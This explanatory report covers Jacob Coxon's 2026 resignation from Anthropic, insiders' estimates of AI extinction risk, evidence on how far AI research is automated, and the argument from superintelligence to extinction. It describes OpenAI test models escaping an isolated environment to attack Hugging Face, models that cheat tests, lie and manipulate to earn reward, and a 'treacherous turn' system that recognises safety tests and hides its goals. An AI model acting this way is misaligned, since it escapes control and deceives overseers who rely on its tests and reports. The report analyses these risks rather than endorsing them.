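# The charge that AI developers are racing recklessly to self-improving superintelligence, and how to judge claimed probabilities of human extinction

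## The accusation and the terms needed to judge it

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of their employees believe that the systems they are helping to build could kill every human being. One of them, a 27-year-old British researcher named Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code before other staff train it to behave in particular ways. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

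Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote in a post that CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. In a follow-up post, included in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he called the risk from present models low. He worried instead about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had thought.

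Some coverage overstated this. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported Hubinger as saying that his employer was not on a path to a plan, which is stronger than "not clearly on track". But the article was careful to note that the number was Hubinger's personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event as they would a failure rate.

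A second current employee backed part of the accusation. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) reported Marks's thread alongside Hubinger's in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Coxon's claim about what insiders believe therefore no longer rests on his word alone, although two colleagues are not a representative sample of the staff.

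### What Coxon argued

Coxon expects that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything, overturn whole fields of work and acquire real power and resources. He wrote that the people building them believe the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who are measured with the press admit in private that they are afraid. He says they carry on because many at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake, while those at Anthropic have but think nobody else would act responsibly, and conclude that they must reach superintelligence first.

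He rejects this last inference. He wrote that rushing alignment "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he thinks there is a better one, in which American developers could agree to slow down. He believes such agreements became more realistic after July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stopping a global race might take more, perhaps a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. He also objects to a private company making this decision in its internal chat on behalf of everyone else.

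Readers attributed claims to Coxon that his posts do not make. He reported what other people think possible but gave no probability of his own, and he did not call the safety work at either company a sham. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what pressure would do later, because people who have to race have to cut corners. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and was not cutting corners at present, and told CNN that current AI does not threaten civilisation. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he also rejects the label of whistleblower because he disclosed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers say to each other.

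He put it more strongly on 5 October, when he testified before the New York City Council that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control to AI, that this "could" end in extinction, and that the companies were being "extremely reckless", as Dugan reported in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Even then, his better-than-even estimate was for loss of control, not extinction, and he gave no date for either.

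A company that cuts no corners can be extremely reckless only if running the race at all is reckless, and that reading fits the rest of what Coxon has said. Before he left, he thought about moving to a safety role but decided that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race", as quoted in Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. Answering him would therefore require showing that taking part in the race is better than the alternatives, which a list of Anthropic's safeguards does not do.

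The weight of his testimony depends on his sincerity and on what he was in a position to know. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value, though he told Axios that he still holds equity in OpenAI. He witnessed first-hand what colleagues say and how fast models improve, but his four months in pretraining at Anthropic presumably taught him less about how the company makes safety decisions.

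The charge is older than his resignation. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, made the case in a book whose title states its thesis, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning spread so widely when so many earlier ones had not. Part of the reason is probably that Hubinger, a senior employee, publicly agreed with it and stayed in his job.

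### Superintelligence, self-improvement, alignment and control

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a September 2026 essay that CBS News excerpted that AI only has to surpass enough human capabilities, not all of them, to be "very useful or very dangerous". AI could become dangerous before it reaches superintelligence, so predicting when superintelligence will arrive is different from predicting when serious danger will begin.

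Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better, with little or no human help. The last condition matters a good deal. When engineers use AI to write their code, research speeds up, but people still choose the questions and check the results, and the work can go no faster than they do. If AI takes over those jobs too, that limit disappears, and so does much of the opportunity to notice that something has gone wrong. Anthropic itself said in June 2026 that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control; the passage appears in Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*

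Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, who posts under the name evhub, argued that most current language models were pretty well aligned but that he remained very worried about alignment in the future. His 2026 reply to Coxon takes the same position. He can consistently call present risk low and put extinction above 10% because the first judgment concerns current systems and the second concerns future ones. Marks is more guarded about the present. In his view, researchers have only methods that can "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

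Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. A system can be misaligned without being out of control. For example, the models that attacked Hugging Face did something nobody had asked them to do, but OpenAI could pause its training and investigate afterwards. Coxon seems to use a stricter definition of control when he says that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet" in the testimony that opens The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. He presumably means that nobody can guarantee what a system will do, which can be true even if people can still switch it off.

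### Extinction and the outcomes people confuse with it

Extinction is the death of all humans, although some forecasting studies count a population under 5,000 as extinct. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Such losses include permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never again decide their own future. Because every extinction is an existential catastrophe, a consistent forecaster cannot give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe.

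The main forecasting studies of AI risk define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, currently over 800 million people, within five years. A pandemic on that scale would qualify even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century. A permanent AI takeover that killed no one would be an existential catastrophe but not a global catastrophe under this definition.

Careful speakers distinguish between loss of control, mass death and extinction. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in the week of Coxon's resignation, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that if this happens "most people could die" (quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). He expects the loss of control but treats mass death as a possible consequence,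 and the death of most people is still short of extinction. OpenAI made a similar distinction in the 2023 announcement examined in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, which listed the disempowerment of humanity and, as a worse case, human extinction.

In conversation, people tend to reduce all of this to "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe, often without specifying the event or period. If one researcher answers 20% and means permanent disempowerment at any time, while another answers 10% and means everyone dead by 2036, the second may well be more alarmed. Similar phrases can also refer to different periods. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which is about four years away, and Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which is ten.

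It is also easy to lose track of the conditions on an estimate. A conditional probability is the probability of an event assuming that something else happens. Christiano's expectation is conditional because it applies only if someone builds superintelligence without better alignment. Hubinger stated no condition, so his figure must also account for futures in which superintelligence does not arrive in time to kill anyone. If he thought it had a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and that virtually all the danger came from it, his "more than 10%" would amount to more than 20% given that it arrives. He has not published such a breakdown with the figure, and the example only shows that someone can honestly state the same view as two quite different numbers.

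### Two claims that can come apart

Coxon's accusation and Hubinger's number are separate claims, although they appeared within a day of each other and readers have mostly treated them as one. The accusation is about whether the developers are behaving as people in their position should, while the number is an estimate of how likely AI is to kill everyone.

The conduct could be reckless even if the probability is small. Suppose a company knowingly runs a one in a thousand risk of extinction to ship a product before its rival, when a few months' delay would have removed most of that risk. Few people would excuse the company because the risk was small. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, came close to conceding this at the New York hearing. According to Dugan, she said she did not know the probability and did not think it mattered whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%,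 because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable".

A high probability of extinction doesn't prove recklessness either. In an invented example, the risk is 20% if a careful developer stays out, because less careful ones will build superintelligence anyway, and 15% if the careful developer takes part. The world is in terrible danger in both cases, but the careful developer has made it somewhat safer by taking part. Coxon attributes roughly this reasoning to Anthropic. If its premises hold, which is a separate question, the company should be judged by how much its participation changes the risk, not by the total risk.

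As evidence of how likely extinction is, Hubinger's estimate is one informed person's judgement about something that has never happened. But it is very good evidence of what people inside Anthropic believe while they continue to build, even if the true probability of extinction is close to zero.

### Recklessness as a four-part test

"Reckless" can be a mere insult, so a definition helps. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for US state legislatures, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and the disregard is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. This definition has four parts, all of which must hold: awareness of the risk, a substantial risk, no adequate justification for taking it, and a gross departure from reasonable conduct. This report uses them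 to analyse the charge, not to reach a legal finding. A criminal court would apply the definition to a particular defendant and offence, under rules of proof that have no counterpart in a public argument about AI.

**Awareness** of the risk separates recklessness from negligence, in which a person should have seen the risk but did not. If OpenAI's decision-makers had not grasped the stakes, their conduct would be better described as negligent. But in contrasting OpenAI with Anthropic, Coxon said only that "many" people at OpenAI had not grasped them, and OpenAI's chief executive signed the 2023 statement. Hubinger and Marks have more or less settled that people at Anthropic are aware of the risk.

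The Code sets no numerical threshold for a **substantial** risk. It refers to the "nature and degree" of the risk, so severity counts along with likelihood. A chance that would be trivial if the harm were a broken window may be substantial if the harm is a death. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, written for a state code that follows the model, states that nobody can precisely define which risks the law forbids a person to ignore.

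Most of the dispute is about **justification**. The Hawaii commentary cites the model code's Reporter, who explained that someone may create even a substantial risk without recklessness in pursuit of a proper purpose. The Reporter's example was a surgeon, who may perform an operation that will probably kill the patient when the patient has no safer option. Coxon holds the developers to nearly the same standard when he demands extraordinary confidence that no better trajectory exists. As he describes it, Anthropic's defence is that no better trajectory exists because rivals will go ahead regardless. He replies that nobody has seriously tried agreeing to slow down. The developers' case also differs from the surgeon's because the people they put at risk cannot refuse.

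Under the Code, a **gross departure** is a departure from how a law-abiding person would act, and a whole industry can fall short of that standard together. Anthropic would pass easily if it were compared only with other frontier developers, even on Coxon's account. But Axios pointed out that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The Code does place the law-abiding person "in the actor's situation", and a developer will say that its situation includes competitors who will not wait.

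## How far AI research is being done by AI

### What the developers say they are building

Coxon's charge starts from the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build AI that improves itself, which the companies do not really dispute. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, in a livestream in autumn 2025, predicted that OpenAI would have AI working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an intern-level system, based on its own measurements. OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

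The automated researcher due in March 2028 would also work under human supervision, so it would fall short of full recursive self-improvement (RSI). OpenAI wrote in the same post that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely, and that it should not necessarily pursue a rapid version. But it called progress towards "aligned RSI" important for its mission. OpenAI seems to have more reservations about speed and safeguards than about pursuing RSI at all.

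Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a long post from June 2026, says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI. The company thinks this trend, given enough computing power, points to a system that could design its own successor. It says such a system is neither here yet nor inevitable, and expects that it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill".

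Coxon is therefore right that the developers are automating AI research on purpose, and OpenAI has even set a date for it. None of them says it intends to remove people from the process altogether, although his accusation rather implies that they do. Still, a company that had automated everything except supervision would be close to removing people altogether.

### How improvement could feed on itself

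Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without causing runaway progress, so a feedback loop is not alarming in itself. Progress would run away only if the loop were strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Let r be the number of times AI capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far. To double capability, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. A team of fixed size would therefore take longer to achieve each doubling, whatever the value of r, which is one reason AI companies keep adding staff and chips.

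Now suppose AI does the research, and AI that is twice as capable does twice as much research in a month. Each doubling of capability still takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but the work is done twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much work, but the work goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much work and 1.19 times as long. The table shows how this builds up if the first doubling takes a year.

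| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | equally long | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 24 months | 57 months | 24.6 years |

At r = 1.2, the intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over nine years. That is physically impossible, so something outside the model would have to stop the process first, but capability might have risen enormously by then. At r = 0.8, progress never stops, but a thousandfold gain takes almost 25 years. Even a modest difference in r therefore changes the outcome greatly, and nobody has measured r well.

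Full automation of AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper disputes the claim by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring one. Even if AI did all the research, progress could fizzle out if ideas became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them. Progress could also accelerate before automation was complete, because the people still involved might not be what limits its pace. Cunningham, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and his colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether acceleration is "self-sustaining", meaning that it would continue even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing.

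### Chips and experiments

The model's assumption that doubling AI's capability doubles the pace of research is generous, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the queue for chips were long, even a very capable automated researcher would spend much of its time waiting.

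Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With computing power fixed, doubling the AI labour multiplies the pace by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The time ratio in the simple model then becomes 2^(1/r − 0.55). Even at r = 1.2, each doubling would take about 22% longer than the last, and r would have to exceed 1.8 before progress sped up by itself.

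The penalty might be smaller or larger, depending on how well clever experimental design can substitute for more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate this, which they describe as inconclusive. They also cite evidence that many algorithmic advances help only in larger training runs. In that case, much better algorithms would bring limited gains until developers had enough chips for those runs.

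Computing power, however, is tripling every year, according to Kwa. Under Greenblatt's formula, that raises research input about 1.6-fold a year without any contribution from AI labour. Better AI also earns more revenue, which buys more chips. The pace of construction and financing limits this second loop, and it can meet political resistance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

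### What the companies have measured

Most of the published figures come from the companies themselves. The best known is the share of Anthropic's merged code written by its AI model, Claude, which rose from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% of lines in May 2026. This may be a slight underestimate, because Anthropic counted only lines that reached production and that it could trace to Claude. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

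Humans can also remain heavily involved when AI writes a large share of the code. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview on a Chinese technology site, reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code. But only 11.9% of pull requests, the batches of changes that programmers submit for review, involved little human interaction.

Anthropic built a prototype R&D Automation Index to measure more than lines of code, and published it in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used internal work records, including Slack messages, to rate the work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At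 AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings, and no outsider has published a check on them. Rating errors alone seem unlikely to explain such a steep rise. But Claude's share of the progress may be smaller than its share of the work, because a company will naturally hand over the tasks that are easiest to specify.

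Anthropic's most dramatic number comes from a test it repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training.

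One would also expect AI to pull ahead early on this kind of task, because each attempt can be timed and checked immediately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that such gains may come in spurts. If a piece of low-level code already uses half of a chip's potential, its speed can at most double. They also think that AI progress could accelerate for a while in narrow, easily checked skills without matching gains in anything else.

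OpenAI has tried to measure success on the tasks its researchers delegate. In its September post, it used an AI classifier to judge how often coding agents succeeded and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), saw a flat trend in OpenAI's results on real research tasks.

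OpenAI's 18 November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, makes that reading harder to defend. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's caveat that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could account for part of the improvement.

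OpenAI's researchers act as if the agents are useful. The median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These figures show how much researchers value the agents, which may differ from how much the agents speed up research.

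OpenAI also scores its models on their ability to contribute to self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 57.9%, against 41.7% for GPT-5.5. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (虎嗅网, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula, so the score cannot mean that self-improvement is 57.9% complete.

### Who has the ideas

The evidence is weaker for choosing what to work on. Anthropic concedes that Claude is still far behind skilled people at choosing goals. To track this gap, it found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which had been shown how the session ended, then compared the answer with the researcher's choice. The answer from the best model of November 2025 was rated better than the researcher's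 choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's was rated better 64% of the time in April 2026.

The 64% figure greatly overstates how well the models compare with people, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human went wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. The improvement from model to model is still real evidence of progress.

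In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

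Agents did worse when nobody supplied such a rubric. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. A Reuters explainer in TimesLIVE reported that agents in what appears to be the same study struggled to identify worthwhile scientific ideas. Two cases cannot establish a general limit, and newer models have come out since. But people with no stake in the agents' success judged this work, which is not true of most of the companies' figures.

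OpenAI's interviews with its researchers from November suggest that AI may be starting to contribute research ideas. According to Infobae, the pretraining researchers for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released with the November report, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people. Some complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", while one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

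How much this matters depends on what drives progress. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) argues that improving components under human direction is radically different from a process that sustains itself. He draws a comparison with attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the parts but cannot get them to keep one another going. He also asks what objective a machine could optimise to arrive at calculus or general relativity, since great discoveries change the framework in which people had been optimising.

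Anthropic answers that AI rarely advances through discoveries of that kind. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was one, but such ideas arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, AI could speed up progress a good deal without having a great idea. Klainerman's objection has more force against I. J. Good's stronger claim of a runaway explosion, because the incremental improvements to a given design may run out. But Klainerman's analogy is only suggestive, because AI developers already have a working system that contributes to its own successor, while chemists have never had a working system to improve.

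### How much faster AI progress has become

Kwa shows how an eightfold increase in code can come with a much smaller increase in progress. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has not helped with anything else, then on a standard economic model eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if coding and other work are moderately good or moderately poor substitutes for each other.

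The calculation assumes that a line of code today is worth as much as a line in 2024, which is doubtful. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for this with a mid-range figure lowers the estimated gain in output per researcher to about twofold. People may also use AI to write barely useful code that they would not have written by hand. Kwa's final estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times. Research also depends on computing power, so under Greenblatt's formula this gain speeds up research overall by a factor of roughly 1.7. Doubling the overall pace would take a gain of about 3.5 times. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

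Staff estimates are higher. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. There is good reason to discount such answers, since METR found in 2025 that developers who believed AI had made them about 20% faster were about 20% slower. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

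Anthropic has officially been more cautious than its staff. In April 2026 it said that the speedup from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. By August, AI had made the company's research significantly faster but still, in its view, not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of* (2026).

The most direct outside evidence comes from an 11-week METR assessment that drew on confidential research, interviews and performance data for unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that the abilities of Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this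 share is uncertain. If the share is right, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, close to the figure that follows from Kwa's estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but both results come from people at METR and neither is precise. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to essential stages of training entirely on its own.

A 1.7-fold speed-up in a company's work is substantial, and it supports Hubinger's remark that self-improvement is happening faster than Anthropic had thought. But it doesn't show that a runaway process has begun, which would require each improvement to make the next one come sooner even if nobody added more people or chips.

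Cunningham and colleagues tried to check whether this is so. They measure algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and estimate that efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. In the simple model, this puts r at about 1. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With r at 1, the acceleration would sustain itself only if those 4.5 points doubled the pace of research, or increased it by about 15% per point.

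The best evidence found does not show that AI can yet sustain the pace of its own improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If Anthropic's staff now really produce four times as much, their output has risen by about 9% per point. A doubling of efficiency would then make research roughly 1.5 times as fast. If outside inputs stopped growing, research would have to become twice as fast for the next doubling to take no longer than the last. At 1.5 times, each doubling would take about a third longer than the one before.

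Cunningham and colleagues stress that this calculation is rough. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and a smaller one would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the return has been rising. The value of r is also uncertain. One estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to around 7%, below the 9% they observe. But OpenAI's use of coding agents has risen sharply, so research inputs may also have grown much faster than threefold, which would push r back down. They conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough, but do not rule out that it soon will be.

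*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys experiments in which AI systems modify their own training data, code or tools. The systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. The studies have not yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### The prospect of an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published a joint paper on where the automation of AI research could lead. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that they included OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, and that they urged policymakers to examine how the industry is building self-improving models. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026) reported that, under some of the paper's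 tentative extrapolations, AI would be automating months-long research projects by mid-2028, close to OpenAI's own target date. The researchers treat an uncontrollable pace as possible. Their extrapolations are about how long a project AI can complete, which does not settle whether r is above or below 1.

Such a warning carries some weight because several of its authors can see data that outsiders cannot, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that an intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect in advance or to rule out, and that public knowledge depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies. OpenAI has said that it and its competitors should have to publish indicators of their progress towards self-improvement.

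## The argument from superintelligence to human extinction

Even if AI research starts to accelerate itself, faster research does not kill anyone. People who fear extinction make several further claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject the rest. Set out in order, the argument is that:

1. people build superintelligence;
2. its goals differ from the ones its developers intended;
3. it gains the means to act on those goals;
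4. people fail to notice in time, or notice and fail to stop it;
5. everyone dies, when they might have survived without power.

All five claims have to be true, so a good reason to doubt any of them lowers the probability of extinction. But they are not independent. A system able to overpower human institutions would probably also be good at hiding its intentions, so anyone who thinks a system could overpower them has less reason to expect a timely warning.

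In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the strong version of the argument, that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques, every human will die. Christiano (2026) defends a weaker version in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. He argues that without better alignment, loss of control is likely but mass death is only possible. He also believes that developers could lower the risk substantially, by slowing down if necessary. The two versions share most of their reasoning and differ mainly on how hard alignment is and how likely loss of control is to cause mass death.

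### Whether anyone will build it

Christiano's case for superintelligence arriving soon rests on the feedback loop in AI research. He calls the evidence very uncertain, but thinks the loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, the first six months after AI research is fully automated could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer was invented. He thinks full automation could easily be several months or several years away. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues put today's feedback below the level needed for progress to sustain itself. That counts against the shortest of these timelines but is little evidence either way on the longer ones.

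Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who founded AMI Labs, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In his view, learning to predict text does not give a system a proper model of the physical world or the ability to plan in it. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him calling AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

If LeCun is right about language models, superintelligence will probably take longer than Christiano fears. But LeCun is trying to build more capable AI by another route, and the argument for extinction doesn't depend on the route. His objection does make evidence from today's models, whether reassuring or alarming, a poorer guide to superintelligence.

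### Why training may not settle a system's goals

Developers train a modern AI system with an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers in small steps until the system's outputs score well. They do not write goals into the system. The process responds only to what the system does, so two goals that produce the same behaviour in training earn the same score.

Suppose developers want a coding agent to write working programs, and they reward it whenever its program passes a set of tests. An agent that aims to write working programs and an agent that aims to pass the tests will behave differently only when a broken program could also pass. If the developers catch the agent cheating and penalise it, the penalty is as consistent with the rule "don't cheat where the developers can see" as with the rule "don't cheat".

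There are signs that this happens. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures in which Christiano argues that current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, he says, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

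Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. The appetites that people evolved served this purpose in the ancestral environment, but contraception now lets people satisfy their sexual appetite without reproducing. By analogy, an AI system trained to be helpful might acquire preferences that make it helpful in training but lead it to behave quite differently once it has more options. The analogy has an obvious weakness, because developers, unlike evolution, inspect their results and try again with a particular aim in mind.

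But inspection has limits if the system understands that it is being inspected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the established term "treacherous turn" for a system that appears aligned in training and reveals other priorities once it is deployed and capable enough. Such a system would have a reason to behave well at first, because developers who noticed its real goals would change them.

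A safety test might then reveal little about whether a system is aligned. Suppose, for illustration, that an aligned system would pass 99% of the time, and a deceptive one, which usually recognises tests, would pass 95% of the time. A pass would multiply the odds that the system is aligned by only 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04. A hundred independent passes would multiply them by about 60. But if the deceptive system recognises all hundred tests by the same clue, the passes are not independent, and together they may be little more informative than one.

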